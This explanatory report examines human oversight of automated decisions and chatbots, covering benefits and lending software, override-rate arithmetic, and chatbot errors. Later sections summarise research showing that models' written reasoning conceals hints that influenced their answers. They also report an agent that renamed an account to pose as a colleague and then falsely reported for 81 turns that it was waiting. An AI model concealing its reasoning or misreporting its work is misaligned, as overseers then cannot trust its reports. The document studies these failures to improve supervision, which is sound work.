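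The interviewees described software that follows rules set by management and shows a traffic light. Green means the front desk should generally approve the loan, and red means it should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently. Staff can also bypass the software when a case does not fit its fields. One banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which an employee processed by hand. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The software showed him as having no income, although the payment easily covered the gap.

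Discretion did not always help the customer. One adviser complained that colleagues refused a sound business because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted. Several interviewees overestimated the software and called it AI, though managers said it contained no machine learning. A loan officer who thinks the system has learned from millions of cases may hesitate to contradict it, although it is applying a rule her own management wrote.

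Züger and colleagues list conditions that affect whether staff disagree with a recommendation, including bonuses and how the bank responds to mistakes. An employee whose bonus depends on loan volume will take different risks from one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Staff who expect serious consequences for a single wrong decision may prefer to follow the recommendation. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, the professionals put their company's interests first.

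This evidence comes from banks' own accounts of how they work, and people tend to describe their own judgement as important. Züger and colleagues did not count overrides or check whether they improved decisions. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court reported that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Both accounts could be true if analysts have real freedom over yellow cases while front-desk staff nearly always follow a red light.

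### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Time and permission may still not be enough. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors at a German university who supervised a chatbot that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and collected four questionnaires.

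The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom. But they called the task boring and "like a chore", and they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week 9 the researchers added five features to the interface and revised the chatbot's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments. Tutors could now filter conversations, for example by length, share them with each other, save them for later, message a student, and receive feedback on their own comments. They valued the filter and the sharing most. In the questionnaires, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but uncertainty about their impact persisted.

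The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can solve this, because somebody in charge has to decide how the chatbot should behave. Without that decision, it is unclear what counts as an error, so nobody can measure how many the tutors caught.

The study did not test whether the new interface improved error detection, and eight tutors using it for about three weeks would have been too small a trial to tell. The filter could make oversight worse, because tutors who choose the most interesting conversations may leave the dull ones unread, much as hiring managers do with the red candidates. An office that copies the filter should let reviewers choose only some of their cases and assign the rest at random.

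### What an override rate can show

Organisations often count overrides because the software records them anyway. The count combines corrections of wrong recommendations with rejections of right ones. With *w* as the share of wrong recommendations, *h* as the hit rate and *f* as the false-override rate,

*override rate = w × h + (1 − w) × f*

Very different offices can have the same override rate. The first three offices below each make 10,000 recommendations and record 100 overrides. The fourth is the earlier example, in which reviewers catch 60 percent of errors and reject 5 percent of correct recommendations.

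| Office | Wrong recommendations | Errors corrected | Right ones overridden | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1% | 20 |
| Poor system, rubber stamp | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 1,900 |
| Mediocre system, random overrides | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1% | 1,080 |
| Fairly good system, eager reviewers | 500 | 300 | 475 | 7.75% | 675 |

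A rate of 1 percent could therefore mean either that the system is excellent or that the review is useless. A higher rate doesn't prove quality either, as the eager reviewers show.

The override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected, because each correction requires an override. If a separate check finds that 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and staff override 1 percent, they have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. Nobody has published such an error rate for Poland, and it would be hard to calculate because experts could disagree about which profile an unemployed person should have had.

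Comparing override rates between offices and over time also helps. If one job centre overrides 8 percent of results and a neighbouring one with similar jobseekers overrides none, the managers probably have different policies. A sudden fall in overrides after a new target takes effect would also be a warning. But setting a target for overrides will make the rate unreliable, because a clerk can meet the target by rejecting a few results at random.

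### What the remedies do and what they cost

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, lists measures for EU institutions that want to assess their own oversight. It warns that oversight cannot make up for a flawed system, and that a system that needs frequent correction should not be in use. The checklist is not a formal test of compliance and cites no trials of the measures.

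The time needed for review depends on the work. Suppose an office takes 20 minutes to decide a claim by hand and 6 minutes to review a software recommendation. For 10,000 claims, using the software reduces the work from 3,333 hours to 1,000. The figures below are for this invented office and leave out preparation and training.

| Measure | Extra hours |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes for each review instead of six | 667 |
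| One planted error for every 100 claims | 10 |
| One claim in 20 decided without the system | 117 |
| A second reviewer for every proposed override | 78 |
| A second reviewer for every claim, and a third when they disagree | 1,114 |
| A full recheck of one decision in ten | 333 |

The EDPS suggests capping the number of cases per shift, giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight, and allowing breaks after distressing decisions. The case limit stops managers from meeting a target by shortening each review. The evidence that time matters is reasonable but indirect. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper, mainly on aviation, which found that time pressure can worsen automation bias. In the experiment with pictures of meals, a group of designs that included a 30-second wait helped people reject wrong suggestions, though overall accuracy hardly changed. More time would have helped the kitchen assistant's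 caseworker only if she had used it to obtain the payslips.

**Planted errors.** The office slips cases with known mistakes into the queue and records whether reviewers catch them and how quickly. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The office has to stop planted cases from affecting real people. Planting errors gives reviewers a reason to keep looking and lets the office measure their hit rate, which it can't get from an override count. If 20 caseworkers each review 40 claims a day, planting one error per 100 claims gives 8 a day. At that rate, the office would need about nine weeks to reach the 370 required to estimate the hit rate to within 5 percentage points. It could also tell caseworkers what they missed, and the older experiments tentatively suggest that such feedback helps. But the office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, which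 would not have included errors involving four-weekly pay.

**Decisions without the system.** Reviewers occasionally decide a case with the recommendation hidden. This keeps their skills in use and shows when they are fading. The call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, who coped well with faulty scores, had learned the job before the score existed. Nobody has tested whether occasional practice prepares reviewers as well. Comparing reviewers' decisions with the hidden recommendations also helps to interpret the override rate. If caseworkers deciding alone differ from the system in 15 percent of cases but override it in only 1 percent when they see its recommendation, the recommendation is changing their decisions, though an expert still has to establish which decisions were right.

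**Power to halt the system.** Any operator who suspects a general fault may stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. This is the only measure here that reaches beyond the reviewer's own cases. A caseworker who understood the two paydays could protect everyone else on four-weekly pay by stopping it. The power imposes almost no burden until somebody uses it, but then every claimant waits, and a false alarm may delay money that people need for rent. The office could limit the damage by stopping only refusals and continuing to pay. A Polish clerk who was afraid to change one profile is unlikely to have used such a power, and the researchers who studied offices and banks did not test it.

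The EDPS wants more than one person to independently review decisions with serious consequences, and a procedure for settling disagreements. The effect of adding reviewers depends on that procedure. The next table uses the eager reviewers described earlier, with 500 wrong recommendations in 10,000, and assumes that their mistakes are independent.

| Procedure | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review | Reviews |
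|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 475 | 675 | 10,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 80 | 926 | 1,006 | 20,000 |
| Second reviewer must confirm each override | 320 | 24 | 344 | 10,775 |
| Two reviewers, a third decides disagreements | 176 | 69 | 245 | 21,143 |

Having a second reviewer confirm overrides adds fewer than 800 reviews and turns a harmful procedure into a useful one, because two people seldom reject the same correct recommendation. But it also makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing, which discouraged the Polish clerks. If caseworkers stopped proposing overrides to avoid the second review, the office would lose the benefit. It could reduce the imbalance by sending some accepted recommendations to the second reviewer too.

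The reviewers' independence is also doubtful. Two caseworkers who read the same misleading summary will often make the same mistake, and both would probably have refused the kitchen assistant. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's answer. Two reviewers who each took ten minutes over every claim would need 3,333 hours, as long as one caseworker needs to decide all the claims by hand.

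Some of the cheaper items on the checklist concern training, for which the EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures. The earlier experiment with job applicants supports this, since warnings about system errors made people check more thoroughly and reminders of their responsibility did not. An office with little money could therefore start by showing caseworkers real mistakes.

### A trial of working conditions

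None of these cases shows what would happen if an organisation gave the same reviewers better conditions. The Polish and British evidence comes from workplaces with poor conditions, the bankers' evidence is self-reported, and the study of tutors did not measure errors.

A large benefits agency could test the effects of time and authority on reviewers' decisions, separately and together, by randomly dividing its teams into four groups. One would continue as before. Another would handle half as many claims per day. A third would keep its workload but get protected authority. Managers could not hold a documented override against anyone in this group, and accepting a recommendation would require as much explanation as rejecting it. The last group would get both changes.

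All four groups would receive the same planted errors. An expert panel that did not know which group a case came from would recheck a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations, giving the agency both the hit rate and the false-override rate. The agency should also record how long each file was open, which documents the caseworker looked at and how often she contacted a claimant or employer. The trial should last at least a year, because attention may fade once the new conditions become routine.

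Detecting a rise of 10 percentage points in the hit rate would again require about 390 planted errors in each group, or 39,000 claims at one error per 100. Both numbers would need to be higher because members of a team influence each other.

If the hit rate rose sharply without many more false overrides, defenders of individual review could fairly say that most offices have never tried it properly. If the hit rate hardly moved even with both changes, Green's doubts about oversight would be much harder to answer. Most of the improvement might come from protected authority, which would be far cheaper than halving the workload. The agency would then have to compare the errors prevented per hour of review with what the same staff could achieve by testing the rules themselves.

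## Whether people can supervise chatbots that advise or decide

More time and authority help a caseworker only if she has something definite to review. A claim usually ends in payment or refusal, and an expert panel can establish which was right. The outcome of a conversation is less clear. Suppose that before claiming the supplement, the kitchen assistant had asked the benefits office's chatbot, "I had two paydays in May, can I still get the money?"

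Other people with the same problem would word the question differently, or mention the second payday only in their third message, so the office cannot test every version in advance. Even the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones.

A chatbot's answers also don't fall into a fixed list of outcomes. An answer might give the limit of 1,500 correctly but leave out that the law counts pay for work done in May. Reviewers could disagree about whether that answer is wrong or just incomplete. Nobody can calculate a hit rate without a standard for what counts as wrong, and the tutors of the statistics chatbot had no such standard.

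Finally, advice takes effect when the user acts on it. If the chatbot answers that 2,200 is over the limit, the kitchen assistant probably never makes a claim. The office then has no file on her and has issued no refusal she could appeal.

### Advice, drafts and transactions

A supervisor's options depend on how the chatbot's output is used. When a chatbot advises the public directly, its answer reaches the user within seconds, and staff can usually only correct it later, if they can still reach them. Legal safeguards for automated decisions mostly do not help the user either, because the chatbot has given information rather than made a decision.

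A chatbot that drafts for an official is easier to supervise, because nothing leaves the office until the official sends it. The summary of the kitchen assistant's file was such a draft. The official can check it against the file, though she may not do so.

An agent that completes the transaction might read a claimant's message about a new job, look up her record, recalculate the supplement and stop the payment. It leaves more traces than a conversation does, since each step reads or changes a record. But an early mistake can affect every later step, and stopping a payment has consequences before anyone reads those traces.

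### Wrong answers to the public

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy excluded applications after travel.

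In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case about a chatbot's wrong answer, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected two defences. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

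The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not disclose what kind of chatbot it used, so the wrong answer may have come from an outdated script rather than a language model. The case is more informative about how companies find such errors. An employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", almost three months after the first application and only after Moffatt had sent a screenshot. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the death to ask about the size of the discount, but the employee who answered did not know what the chatbot had promised, and there is no evidence that they discussed applying after the trip.

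New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in October 2023 to answer questions from business owners, gave wrong legal advice. Colin Lecher reported for The Markup in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash. Both are illegal in the city. Landlords there must also accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. An official who saw only the correct answer would have missed the problem.

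The city kept the chatbot online after the report and added stronger warnings that its answers could be wrong. A warning does little for a shopkeeper who asked the chatbot because she did not know the law. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would shut the chatbot down, citing its cost and poor quality.

Newer models still have this problem. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics, such as where and when to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14 percent of the answers were wrong or out of date. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit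 replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

These rates apply to the testers' questions, which may be harder or easier than those voters typically ask. They still matter because a voter who goes to the wrong place on election day may have no time to find the right one. In all three cases, someone outside the organisation documented the errors. Many other chatbots may make errors that nobody has looked for.

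### Approving drafts and taking over

Having an official approve every answer before it goes out looks safest. Suppose the benefits office receives 2,000 questions a day, and an official needs six minutes to answer one or two minutes to check a draft. Checking drafts would take about 67 hours of work a day instead of 200, so the office would still need about nine full-time staff. Spending only ten seconds on each draft would save more time, but the checks would then resemble those at Cigna, where doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

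A well-written draft is also hard to read critically. An official who knows the rule on earnings may still accept a paragraph that leaves it out, because nothing in the paragraph is false. She could write down her own answer in a word or two before opening the draft. The experiments on slowing reviewers down suggest this would help her reject wrong drafts, though she might also reject more correct ones.

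In the other common arrangement, the chatbot answers alone until something triggers a takeover by a person. The trigger may be a request for a human, a repeated question, or the model's low confidence. The repetition trigger is useful for the bank customers who got stuck in loops with their chatbots. But people ask for a human when they already doubt the answer, and Moffatt had no reason to doubt what the chatbot said. The confidence trigger misses mistakes that the system makes confidently, as it does in referral generally.

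A trigger based on the topic would have worked better in all three cases. The office could pass every question about entitlement, prices, deadlines or legal duties to staff, whatever the chatbot's confidence, but these are probably most of the questions people ask a benefits office. A cheaper version has officials write the answers on such topics in advance, and uses the language model only to recognise the question and choose the text. This restores a fixed list of answers that somebody can read. The model can still choose the wrong text, but that is a much narrower error, and the office can test for it with a few hundred differently worded questions.

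### How many transcripts to read

Most offices will let their chatbot answer directly and read some of the conversations afterwards. If a share *p* of conversations contains an error, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the office needs

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*

For an error rate of 1 percent this gives 299 transcripts. At the 14 percent of the voting test, 20 answers would have been enough, so a chatbot as unreliable as that has no excuse for going unnoticed. Rare errors are much more expensive to find, and readers do not recognise all of them. If they recognise only half, the rate of errors they can see is *p*/2:

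| Conversations with an error | Transcripts if readers recognise every error | Transcripts if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 42 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

A reviewer who spends four minutes on each transcript needs about 20 hours to read 299 transcripts and about 200 hours to read 2,995. A chatbot that has 100,000 conversations a month with an error rate of 0.1 percent still gives 100 people wrong advice each month.

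An office that reads 299 transcripts and finds no errors may want to report that fewer than 1 percent of its chatbot's answers are wrong. That is reasonable only if its readers recognise every error. If they recognise half, the office can claim only that fewer than about 2 percent are wrong. It can measure how many errors its readers recognise by planting transcripts with known errors among the real ones. Readers can also miss an error because they share it. A caseworker who wrongly believes that earnings count by the date of payment will approve an answer that says so, however many transcripts she reads.

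Random sampling is a poor way to find errors that affect few people badly. Suppose one conversation in 200 is about four-weekly pay and the chatbot gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 299 conversations would contain only one or two of these on average. If the office searches its transcripts for questions about four-weekly pay and reads 20 of them, it will find 20 errors. It should sample each topic separately, and take more from topics where a mistake could leave someone unable to pay her rent. The office still has to think of which topics to search for, and appeals and complaints are a good place to find them.

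The office can also test the chatbot by asking it questions. If the chatbot answers a question wrongly one time in ten, a single test will miss the error 90 percent of the time, but asking 29 times gives a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Software can ask the questions every night, and an official has to write each correct answer only once. These tests should use the same website as the public, given the dispute about Claude's interfaces. The office must repeat them whenever the provider changes the model, because the earlier transcripts came from a different system.

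### Why a model's reasons may not explain its answer

A reviewer who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to explain, and the reply will usually be clear and relevant. But the model generates its reasons the way it generates all its text, by producing a likely continuation, and they need not match the calculation behind the answer. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which might seem more trustworthy.

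Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used hints to test whether such written reasoning reveals what influenced a model's answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the suggested option, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models in training for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints almost always, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

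The hints were artificial, but models also give misleading reasons without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and then whether B is longer than A. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Something else, perhaps a preference for "yes", produced this pattern, so the arguments cannot both have been the real reason. Such contradictions occurred in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning.

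*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

All these models are more than a year old, and the rates differed greatly between them, so the figures are not a reliable guide to today's chatbots. They do show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on the paired questions but poorly on the hints, so a good result on one test does not mean that a model's explanations can be trusted in general.

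An agent system's final answer may not come from the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that divide up a task. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who asked the model to justify that answer would have received reasons for an answer the model had not produced.

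An office can learn more by changing details of the case than by asking the chatbot for its reasons. If the office suspects that a claimant's foreign name influenced a draft refusal, it can run a counterfactual test by replacing the name, running the case 50 times with each version and comparing the results. A single run of each version would prove little because the chatbot's answers vary between runs.

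### Sources, logs and a fixed last step

A reviewer can often judge an answer without knowing what caused it. Quotations are the easiest thing to check. If the chatbot has to quote the passage it relies on, software can confirm that the words appear in the current version of the official's guide, and a person can judge whether they support the answer. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the policy page, but a reader had to compare that page with the chatbot's answer to find the error. In the experiments on explanations from other kinds of model, reviewers also did best when they could verify the answer itself. A quotation does not help if the guide is wrong or the relevant sentence is missing.

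The reviewer can also check a log, which should list the records an agent opened, what it found there, which programs it called and what it changed. The surrounding software has to write this log, because an agent's own summary of its work is another piece of generated text. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get an address from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its reports would have reassured a supervisor, but the log showed that it had renamed the account.

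Evidence that could expose an error seems to be common. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and in 72 percent of them the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. The first mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, and the failure much later. An official who approves only the last step would therefore see the result of a mistake made many steps earlier.

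These figures need some caution because a language model did the annotation and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. The collections also contain only failed runs, which leaves out agents that noticed a contradiction and recovered, so the study does not show how often agents ignore evidence in general. It does suggest that when an agent fails, the log often contains signs of the problem that a person or a second program could find during the run.

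The third option is to keep the language model out of the last step. The agent may collect the facts and talk to the claimant, but a fixed rule calculates the supplement, and the payment system rejects anything outside set limits. This prevents the agent from inventing an entitlement or paying someone 100,000 by mistake. The office can test the rule on its own, and a reviewer needs to check only its inputs, such as the pay and the period worked. This seems the most promising arrangement for benefits, though a rule that people can read can still produce bad decisions. The office's income rule would have refused the kitchen assistant even if the agent had made no mistakes.

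### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

The closest experiment to supervising an agent at work comes from programming. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect, an error the checks did not detect, in the last two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

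Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a result, or 39 percent. They missed the other 43, and for 34 of those they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident about the code they got wrong as about the code they got right, so an office could not find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Few of the misses came from people who did nothing. The numbers below show how far the participants got:

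| Stage | Silent defects out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's particular risks | 40 |
| Produced a result that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the result meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect by other means. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions didn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. The hardest part was thinking of an input that could show that the code was wrong.

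After three tasks the participants saw their results, and their success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice, rather than feedback, may explain some of the gain. Experienced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners, but there were only seven experienced programmers and six beginners.

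A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

Some of this applies to offices. A wrong draft that reads well and passes every automatic check is like a silent defect, and the caseworker also has to think of the one fact that would contradict it. The result about confidence probably applies too, since it is consistent with the finding that the clinicians' confidence hardly changed when they received wrong advice.

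The average success rate of 39 percent does not transfer to office casework. Success varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks, so a different set of defects would have produced a different average. Two thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong, far more than an office would tolerate, and people who see so many errors may watch more closely than a caseworker who has seen none for a month. On the other hand, some participants put in less effort because nothing important depended on the tasks. The success rate also does not measure how often reviewers would spoil correct work.

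Programmers have one large advantage over caseworkers. The participants' instructions contained every requirement, and they could run the code as often as they liked with any input. A caseworker can't test a claimant's circumstances this way, and her instructions don't include the missing payslip. But the office can test its software the same way. It could invent a worker who earned 1,200 in May and had two paydays, put her claim through the agent and see whether it pays. That test takes a few minutes, but as with the charge with an equal refund, somebody has to think of it.

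### Britain's regulator on agents

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report, states that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal data. It adds that an agent has no legal status of its own, although some organisations may try to hold one responsible for mistakes. Rivers told Air Canada something similar, but the ICO was writing about data protection, not bad advice. The ICO's *Next steps* states that the report reflects early thinking and is not guidance.

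On 8 October 2026 the ICO published a 37-page call for evidence on AI agents, which sets out how it reads existing law on six themes, including automated decision-making. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson of the ICO as saying that day that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, notes that the document is not binding, but that the answers will inform the planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

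The ICO's requests show that it expects difficulty in tracing what AI agents do. Among the 30 requests counted in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026), the ICO asks how organisations record which agent did what, in logs that reveal tampering. It also asks for audit trails that show whose data an agent used, and for evidence of how logging helps organisations comply with the law when a decision has several stages.

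The ICO's draft criteria for meaningful human involvement assume that a reviewer can find the decision and get to it in time, which may not hold for agents. If an agent checks a record, decides that a message concerns a change of income, recalculates the supplement and stops the payment, the damage may come from how it interpreted the message, while the official approves the stopped payment. The ICO acknowledges that many of the problems will require technical solutions as well as policy. Its call closed on 20 November. For now, British offices are responsible for their agents' mistakes but have no specific rule on how to supervise them.

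Liability gives an office that uses a chatbot a reason to look for its errors, though a fairly weak one if few people make claims. Air Canada paid 812 dollars when it lost a case over its chatbot's error. An airline could lose many such cases before they cost more than paying a team to read transcripts.

### Testing supervision with invented claimants

For chatbots that advise the public, researchers could settle much of the question by posing as claimants. A panel of experts would invent several hundred situations, including the two paydays, and write the correct answers. The researchers would then ask the chatbot about these situations in many different wordings. The office would randomly assign each conversation to one of three arrangements: the chatbot answers alone, an official takes over on set topics, or an official approves each draft. The researchers would count the wrong answers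 that reached the user and how many users would have given up waiting, since someone who leaves without an answer may lose her money too.

Researchers would need about 1,140 conversations per arrangement to reliably distinguish an error rate of 4 percent from one of 2 percent. Sampling needs a separate trial, because reading transcripts helps only later users. Several offices could each spend the same number of staff hours, some on approving drafts and others on reading transcripts and correcting the chatbot's sources. After three months, the researchers would ask every office's chatbot the same questions. If the second group's chatbots gave fewer wrong answers, supervision after the fact would be justified, but staff would still have to reach the people who got bad advice in the meantime.

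To test how well people supervise agents, the office could build a copy of its systems, fill it with invented claims and plant silent errors at different steps. Some caseworkers would approve only the final transaction. Others would see the log and the original documents, and confirm each fact before a fixed rule calculated the result. A third group would decide the same claims without an agent. The researchers would record how often caseworkers caught errors, how often they overrode correct results and, most importantly, how many wrong payments and refusals went through.

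Supervision of the agent would be sufficient for this work if no more harmful errors got through than when caseworkers worked without the agent, including on unusual claims. If caseworkers who approved only the final transaction missed most of the planted errors while those who confirmed the facts caught them, the office should stop relying on final approval. If both groups missed them even with payslips on the screen, the office should not let the agent complete such transactions.
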